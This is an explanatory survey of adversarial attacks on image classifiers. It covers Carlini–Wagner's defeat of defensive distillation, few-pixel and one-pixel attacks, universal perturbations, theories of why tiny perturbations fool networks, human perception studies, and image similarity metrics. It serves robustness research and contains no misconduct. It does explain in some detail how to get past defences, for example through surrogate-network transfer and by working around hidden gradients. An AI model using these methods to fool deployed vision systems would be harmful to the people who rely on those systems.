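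The attack's improvement over earlier ones depends on the norm. When it could pick the easiest wrong class, its average L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, which evidently had not been finding the nearest boundary. For L∞ with random targets, the gain over a repeated fast gradient sign attack was small, 0.013 against 0.014. On ImageNet photographs, the L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.004, or one step out of 255, to produce some wrong label. Carlini and Wagner write that changing only the lowest bit of each pixel could produce any label they wanted, but their average changes for chosen labels were larger than that, about 1.5 steps for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely one.

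### The defeat of defensive distillation

The attack became well known because it broke a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to smooth a network's output so that small changes to the input would have less effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network with a modified softmax that first divides every score by a number T, called the temperature.
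2. Run this network on the training pictures and record its probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size with those probabilities as its labels, still dividing by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defeated the defence on 96.4% of MNIST digits by making three small adjustments to a standard attack, including shrinking the numbers that enter softmax.

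Their three new attacks followed in August. They rebuilt the defence with T at 100, the setting its inventors had found most effective, and attacked 1,000 test pictures from each dataset. Every version succeeded on every picture, with and without the defence. These are the average distortions for random target classes:

| Version | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
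|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation, a defence that supposedly stopped nearly all attacks, stopped none of these. Carlini and Wagner conclude that it adds almost nothing, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distortions rose by about 80%. Even there, an L∞ change of 0.023 is only about six steps out of 255.

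### Why distillation had only hidden the gradient

Training divides the second network's scores by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. The scores are not divided when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the scores for each picture and found an average of 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

If there are two classes and one leads by 5 points, softmax gives the other a probability of 0.7%. If the lead is 500 points, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The slope of the loss also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the slope gets no direction in which to change the input.

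But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't move the boundary, because equal scores stay equal. In the two-pixel example, the score becomes 100 and the weights become (300, 400), so the smallest step is −100 · (300, 400) / 250,000, or (−0.12, −0.16), the same as before. A real distilled network is not an exact copy with larger scores, which could explain the modest differences in the table. The Carlini–Wagner penalty works because it uses the scores directly, and the scores still have slopes to follow.

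The effect of temperature supports this explanation. In the original experiments on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 5 and then to 100 cut the older attack's success from 91% to 24% and then 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their L2 attack and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Dividing the scores by T again also fixed the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used.

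It did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. The few-pixel attack also failed when they applied it to the scores, because it gives equal weight to changes in every class's score, even for classes with no chance of being predicted, and distillation magnifies those irrelevant changes.

An attacker can also avoid the hidden gradient by using a surrogate network. Carlini and Wagner altered images of digits until an ordinary network misclassified them by a wide margin, set by the parameter κ, then tested the images on a distilled network. Nearly all of them fooled a second ordinary network once κ reached 20. Fooling the distilled network as reliably took a κ of 40, so the defence made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. They recommended testing any new defence for transfer in this way, and in 2017 they used adapted versions of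 their attack against ten detectors of adversarial examples.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the few-pixel attack that distillation had stopped. The attack calculates how each pixel affects the score of every class and builds a "saliency map" of the most useful pixels, which raise the target class's score and lower the total score of the other classes. Few single pixels do both, so the attack picks pairs. One pixel might raise the target's score by 5 but also raise the others' total by 0.1, while another lowers the target's score by 0.5 and the others' total by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target's score by 4.5 and lower the others' total by 5.9. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recalculates the map and repeats.

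In 270,000 attempts on MNIST digits, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) reached the chosen label 97.1% of the time, and the successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. JSMA is greedy and never reverses a change. On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, it changed 56 pixels on average to reach a random target, while their L0 attack changed 16.

Papernot and colleagues also ran one of the early studies with human observers, recruiting 349 people through the online service Mechanical Turk. Each person saw three images and was asked whether each one was a digit and, if so, which one. People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% beyond that. The paper concludes that people can't perceive the perturbation, but the study never asked whether an image looked altered,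 and a digit can be visibly altered and still legible. Even changes below the 14.29% threshold made the digits somewhat harder to read, roughly doubling the error rate.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, note that such specks can be easy to see, and changed just one pixel. Their attack needs only the network's output probabilities. It keeps 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour, and produces new ones by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it works better. This repeats for up to 100 rounds, so a single attempt can take 40,000 queries.

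Changing one pixel was enough to cause misclassification for 68.36% of CIFAR-10 pictures, averaged over three networks. Those pictures came from a version of the dataset on the competition site Kaggle, in which many had already been blurred, rotated or given bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10, under somewhat stricter conditions, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%, and on ImageNet, against AlexNet, the rate was 16.04%. The attack sets no limit on how much the pixel changes, so a change with an L0 norm of one can be a bright red dot on a blue sky. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *GreedyFool* that the same change is easier to see in a smooth area than in a textured one, and that brightness and colour also affect how visible it is.

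### One pattern for many pictures

All these attacks calculate a new perturbation for every picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that works on most pictures. Their program goes through a set of training pictures with the current pattern added. Whenever a picture keeps its label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, and the program adds that change to the pattern and trims the pattern back to the size limit. It repeats the pass through the pictures until the pattern changes enough labels.

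With 10,000 training pictures and an L∞ budget of 10 out of 255, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet pictures, depending on the network. A pattern made for VGG-19 also changed 53.6% to 73.5% of the labels given by five other networks. An attacker could therefore prepare one pattern on a surrogate network and add it to any picture without further calculation.

The drawback is that the pattern is larger than changes made for individual pictures. In an L2 version of the test, its norm was about 4% of a typical picture's, roughly twenty times what DeepFool needed per picture on GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the patterns "quasi-imperceptible", and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains the "quasi" by noting that a 4% distortion is often just visible to people.

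### Which minimum-norm attacks evaluators use now

Researchers still measure the smallest change that works, but mostly with faster methods. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 robust models with seven minimum-norm attacks, not including Carlini–Wagner. FMN and PDPGD handle the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. APGDmin, a new variant of projected gradient descent, handles all but L0, and ALMA handles L1 and L2. DDN and PDGD handle only L2, and σ-zero handles only L0. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a paper on how far to trust robustness tests, also cites DDN, FMN and σ-zero. AutoAttack includes another minimum-norm attack, FAB.

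APGDmin saves time by not searching for c. It keeps a perturbation budget for each picture, shrinking it after a success and widening it after a failure, and so approaches the boundary in a single run of 500 steps. Carlini and Wagner's full search took 200,000 steps, though they found that 20,000 usually worked nearly as well.

Scionis and colleagues run several attacks on each picture and keep the smallest successful change, so they can calculate robust accuracy at every budget. They compared this method with AutoAttack on 13 models not used to choose the combination of attacks. Over the whole range of budgets, their strongest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models for L2 and 10 for L∞. At the usual single L∞ budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5. AutoAttack was ahead there by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little reason to switch from it for a leaderboard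 with one fixed L∞ budget.

The stronger argument for the new method is that testing at a single budget and norm doesn't show how models perform at others. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Changing the norm can matter even more. The model that ranked first under L∞ kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard L∞ budget, but only 9.1% at the standard L1 budget.

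All seven attacks rely on gradients, so they can't reliably test a defence that obscures gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which helps test such defences because it doesn't use gradients.

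## Why such small changes work: measuring how much a network accepts as a cat

Minimum-norm attacks show how close a network's class boundaries lie to ordinary pictures, but they do not explain why. One explanation is the linear argument, that thousands of tiny aligned changes add up. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed another explanation, that a network accepts such a vast range of images as "cat" that some of them are close to any picture.

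### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence. For a class c and pictures made of D values between 0 and 1:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Any grid of pixel values, including pure static, can belong to the set of inputs a network accepts as a cat. To sample from this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with random pixel values and follow the gradient that raises the log-probability of "cat" until the network's confidence passes 90%. The method resembles projected gradient descent, but with no limit on how much the pixels can change. With a standard network, the resulting image still looks like static to a person.

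They estimate the dimension of the set from many such samples, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2, and variances of 1, 0 and 0 give 1. The ratio therefore counts directions, giving little weight to those with little variation.

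The other estimate, two-nearest-neighbour (2NN), divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. These ratios get closer to 1 as the set's dimension increases. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. An accurate estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so for high-dimensional sets the method gives only a lower bound.

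| Network and pictures | Values per picture | PR, network's set | PR, real photographs | 2NN, network's set | 2NN, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
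| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not estimated | not estimated |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so the set for a caption contains the images that score at least 0.6 against it. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25, so ordinary photographs of cats fall outside CLIP's "cat" set. The set for a caption of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

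Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the network's set and the photographs "exponential misalignment". The word "dimension" is slightly misleading, because in the strict sense every network's set has all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is 95% confident in "cat", a small enough change to any pixel leaves it above 90%. The set of images that people accept as cats also has all 3,072, since people still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel. The estimates measure how widely the samples spread, and they compare the network's set with photographs of cats, which are only some of the images a person would accept. People don't see cats in static, though, so the comparison still reflects a real difference.

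The sampling method also affects the result. Each sample starts as noise, which varies in every direction, and the procedure stops as soon as confidence reaches 90%. If a slight change is enough to reach that level, the samples keep nearly all the spread of the noise. The participation ratio of 3,060 therefore partly reflects how close every noise image is to the set.

### Why a large set is close to everything

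Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a toy model. Two values drawn at random between 0 and 1 each have a variance of 1/12, so their average squared difference is 1/6. The average squared distance between two random images with D values is therefore D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10.

Now replace one of the images with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point. Differences along the ellipsoid's own d directions mostly stop mattering, because some point of the ellipsoid can match the other image in those directions. Only the remaining D − d directions contribute in full:

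average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The second term is what remains if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough. The first term is 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060.

A budget of 8/255 on every value allows a squared distance of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The first term falls below 3 only when d exceeds 3,054. In the paper's simulation, which uses ellipsoids of limited radius, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, still far above the attacker's limit of about 3. The toy model explains why a higher dimension shortens the distance, but its distances are longer than those of real attacks.

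### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller sets, and smaller sets should lie further away. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the squared distance from a noise image to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, and ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

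People can recognise a horse, a dog and a deer in a few samples from one network with 71% robust accuracy. The sets those samples came from had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, and its participation ratios ran from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". Much of the gain in robustness evidently came before some of the sets had shrunk much.

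All of this evidence is correlational. Salvatore and colleagues did not shrink a network's sets and check whether robust accuracy rose, so adversarial training may shrink the sets and raise robust accuracy separately. Only the toy model derives distance from dimension. The fixed 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on test pictures they label correctly. The images that pass the threshold are therefore unusually extreme for these networks, which could by itself make the set look smaller and further away.

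### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had offered a different explanation: the perturbations contain patterns that really do help to classify pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero:

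- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each picture and the feature becomes f(x + δ).

Suppose every cat photograph contained a faint stripe pattern one brightness step above the background, and every dog photograph contained the same pattern one step below. The pattern would identify cats perfectly, but a change of two steps would turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such a non-robust feature because it improves accuracy as much as ears or a tail would.

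To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Perturb the picture until the classifier gives it the new class, with an L2 budget of 0.5 (about two steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly).
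4. Relabel the picture with the new class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

A person would see a dog labelled "frog". The experiment was repeated on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
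|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% under the fixed rule is more striking because it has to come from the perturbations. Every dog in that training set is labeled "frog", so a classifier that had learned from the visible animal would call every test dog a frog and score close to zero. In the random version, the perturbations may also have added traces of visible features, though a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that these account for only a little of the accuracy.

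The reverse experiment removed non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, altered an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on these altered pictures gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 0% robust accuracy, and full adversarial training gave 70.9%. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, although training on the altered pictures gave less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

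According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups debated the findings in the journal *Distill*, and even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended them. One participant, Preetum Nakkiran, also built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

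Non-robust features might explain why a robust network's entire set shrinks, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that they can't. Without non-robust features to exploit, the sampling procedure has to make large, visible changes before the network becomes confident, and those changes overwrite the starting noise and reduce the spread of the samples.

### Features that share directions

One possible explanation for why small changes work is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has outputs. A layer that outputs m numbers has room for only m perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "truck" is (0.6, 0.8). Activating "truck" by 1 then also adds 0.6 to the reading for "cat". This interference usually stays small because few features are active in an ordinary picture,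 but an attacker can activate many at once. If fifty features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and each rise by 0.2, together they add 1 to the reading for "cat".

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features active less often, the networks packed more of them in and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when the features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is called superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to adjust superposition directly. They measured it indirectly, by how accurately a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features,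 could reconstruct that activity. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, projected gradient descent found perturbations close in direction to those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

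The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predictions and the results was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network labelled just 58.7% of normal pictures correctly. Attacks still succeeded when the layer had ten dimensions and the classes overlapped little, so overlap in that layer can't be the main reason those attacks worked, although earlier layers may also contain superposition. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

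A follow-up from August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), connected superposition with non-robust features. It used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition.

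The set-up makes this link rather easy to find. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the attack could easily overwhelm a weak feature, and losing one added little to the reconstruction error. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. Nobody has yet shown the same link in a real image classifier.

### What each explanation predicts

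| Explanation | Transfer between networks | What would remove adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very large sets of accepted images | No clear prediction | Networks whose sets are about as narrow as the range of real photographs |
| Non-robust features | Common, because networks trained on similar data learn the same features | Training that excludes these features, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy |
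| Superposition | Common only if the networks arrange their features in similar ways | More dimensions, or fewer features to store |

If the "cat" set is very large, every picture has a short route into it, but a route into one network's set may not lead into another's. Researchers have tested what the other explanations predict about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the dataset in which every class had moved to the next label. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made on the original network, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared non-robust features. Nakkiran's examples, from which a classifier learned nothing useful, also didn't transfer.

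Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of features also affects whether attacks transfer. They trained small networks to compress seven classes into two dimensions and compared 45 pairs of networks under each of three conditions. When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a ring, the networks arranged the classes almost identically and 98% transferred. The networks within each condition had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so shared features alone did not guarantee transfer. Whether this holds for large image classifiers is unknown.

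Evidence from attempts to remove the problem is harder to interpret. Adversarial training goes with narrower sets of accepted images, less use of non-robust features and less superposition all at once, so its success doesn't favour any one explanation. A better test would change only one of these, without adversarial training. The altered training pictures made by Ilyas and colleagues come closest, though producing them required an adversarially trained network.

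### Whether the perturbations also influence people

If perturbations contain real features of the target class, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had to fool ten networks at once, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They were plainly visible, changing pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255.

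People made more mistakes on these pictures than on controls with the same perturbation flipped upside down. A later paper by many of the same researchers, which appears to include the same experiment, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the target class more often than chance. This is better evidence, because a perturbation that only spoiled the picture would not favour one wrong answer. Typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time.

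That later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 out of 255. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose which looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they chose the version perturbed towards the named class about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the effect grew with the budget.

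A perturbation that changes a network's label nearly every time shifted people's forced choice between near-identical pictures from 50% to perhaps 55%, so the result doesn't mean that people saw a cat. The direction of the effect still supports Ilyas and colleagues, because static unrelated to the target class should not affect the choice. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to, and they found that networks that rely more on shape matched people more closely.

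Single brain cells may be more sensitive to small image changes than people's choices suggest. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They refined their perturbations over six days to change each site's response as much as possible. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. An L2 change of about 2.5, roughly equal to turning two black pixels white, could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. The experiment didn't test whether the monkey misrecognised anything, and the brain may cancel such errors by combining signals from many cells.

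Robust networks don't necessarily classify pictures as people do, even though some of their samples look like real animals. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 pictures from an image generator. They optimised each picture so that two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave it different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between those labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The majority choice of the other participants matched a given person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

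The average for the four networks had to be 50%, because each picture was made so that two of them disagreed, and only one could agree with a given person. A single network could have done much better than the rest, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

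## Similarity metrics: where formulas and human observers disagree

Many papers treat any perturbation below a small size limit as invisible. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured their attacks with a norm such as L2 or L∞. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Image compression engineers have developed other measures, called similarity metrics, which attack papers now often report too. Several groups have compared both norms and similarity metrics with the judgments of human observers.

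### PSNR and SSIM

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes. For a picture with n values between 0 and 255:

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n = ‖δ‖₂² / n

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. It is the L2 norm on another scale, so the two rank perturbations identically for pictures of the same size. Changing every pixel value by the full budget gives the lowest PSNR possible within that budget, which is 48.1 dB at 1/255, 36.1 dB at 4/255 and 30.1 dB at 8/255.

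The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures, for example 7 by 7 pixels. Let μ be the mean of the original window and σ its standard deviation, with μ′ and σ′ for the altered window. The covariance, cov, is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. SSIM multiplies three terms:

luminance = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

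structure = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

Each term equals 1 when the windows match. The constants, usually 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very flat. The score for a picture is the average of its windows' scores.

### The same error in a smooth patch and a textured one

Take a grey patch with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, which is fairly smooth. Make one copy in which every pixel is 8 steps brighter, and another in which a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 8. Every pixel has changed by 8 in both copies, so the L2 norm, the L∞ norm and the PSNR are the same. SSIM is not:

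| Original patch | Change | PSNR | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10 | 8 brighter everywhere | 30.1 dB | 0.997 | 1 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Standard deviation 10 | Noise of ±8 | 30.1 dB | 1 | 0.976 | 0.822 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation 50 | Noise of ±8 | 30.1 dB | 1 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| Perfectly flat | Noise of ±8 | 30.1 dB | 1 | 0.478 | 1 | 0.48 |

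Brightening moves the mean from 100 to 108 and leaves the pattern alone. Independent noise leaves the mean alone but adds its own variance, 64, to the patch's variance of 100. The covariance stays at 100, because the noise has nothing to do with the original pattern. Since C₃ is half of C₂, the contrast and structure terms combine into one fraction:

(2 · 100 + 58.5) / (100 + 164 + 58.5) = 0.80

With a standard deviation of 50, the patch's variance is 2,500 and an extra 64 hardly matters. Human vision works in a broadly similar way. Noise that is obvious against a blue sky can disappear in gravel or fur, an effect called texture masking. The smallest change an observer can detect, which psychologists call the just noticeable difference, depends on the picture and on where in the picture the change falls, so no single ε can mark the limit of what people see.

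SSIM's formula includes texture masking, but testing whether it includes the right amount requires human observers.

### Colour differences

SSIM in its original form uses brightness alone, so it can miss a change of colour. CIEDE2000, a standard from the International Commission on Illumination, measures the difference between two colours. It first converts red, green and blue values into lightness, chroma (how strong the colour is) and hue. In outline:

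ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + a correction that matters mainly for blues ]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The divisors shrink differences that people find hard to see. S_C, for example, is 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma, which makes it 1 for grey and 2.8 for a fairly strong red with a chroma of 40. A chroma difference therefore counts nearly three times as much near grey as in the red. As a rule of thumb, a ΔE of about 1 is just visible when two plain patches lie side by side. The formula compares pixels one pair at a time, so it does not account for texture.

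### Comparing the features inside a network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, compares pictures by their effect on an image classifier, commonly AlexNet:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the outputs of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one for each kind of pattern the layer detects.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. Subtract the lists for the two pictures, square the differences and multiply each by a weight.
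4. Add up the results at each position, average over the positions in each layer, and add the layers together.

In symbols, where a and a′ are the scaled outputs for the two pictures, w is the weight for each kind of pattern k, and layer l has Nₗ positions:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σ over positions and patterns of wₖ (aₖ − a′ₖ)²

A higher LPIPS score means the pictures are less alike. The weights come from human judgements. People saw a reference picture with two distorted versions and chose the closer one, and training adjusted the weights so that the metric made the same choice. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) writes LPIPS as a squared straight-line distance between two lists of features, with each feature multiplied by the square root of its weight. For AlexNet and a 64 by 64 picture, each list has 31,872 numbers.

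LPIPS scores from different papers are often not comparable, because they depend on the network, the image resolution and the version of the formula. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) left out the learned weights and took the square root of the total. They also found that AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses a network's features, but it compares their overall statistics instead of subtracting them position by position. Two photographs of the same lawn have different blades of grass in every position but similar statistics, so DISTS can rate them as alike when PSNR would not.

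The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. It runs each set through the Inception network and calculates the mean and the spread of the features. With a single feature, the formula would be:

FID = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over one set, and m′ and s′ are those over the other. The full version compares about 2,000 features at once, using covariance matrices in place of s and s′. A single picture has no spread, so FID can't compare one original with one altered copy. It also ignores which original goes with which copy, so shuffling the altered pictures would leave the score unchanged. A low FID means that the altered pictures resemble the originals as a group, though a few may still be badly damaged.

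### Finding the just noticeable difference with arrow keys

To test the norms, Sen and colleagues had people adjust perturbations. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and changed each in ten ways. Two came from attacking the Inception v3 classifier, one with the fast gradient sign method and the other with projected gradient descent (PGD). The other eight moved a chosen group of values by equal amounts, raising values below 128 and lowering the rest. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could also step back to the original.

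The researchers recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks, in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20. These are some of the median results, in brightness steps out of 255:

| Photograph | Values changed | Change at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values scattered at random | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
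| Panda | 288 red values scattered at random | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Panda | Every value in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Every value in the picture | 9.5 |

The two cat results rule out every p-norm as a measure of what people notice. If s values each change by a steps, the p-norm is a · s^(1/p). Both changes affect 288 values, so at the same a their norms are equal for every p. Yet people noticed the change around the eyes at a much smaller a, presumably because they look at eyes. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, changing more of the picture made the change harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

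The comparison with real attacks supports the patch example. On the macaw picture, people noticed the PGD perturbation at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, but they didn't notice a reduction in contrast across the whole picture until the norm reached 4,402. Averaged over the picture's 268,203 values, these are root-mean-square changes of about 2 and 8.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. On the panda picture, people noticed the fast gradient sign method's perturbation at a median of about 4 steps per value, half the common budget of 8/255.

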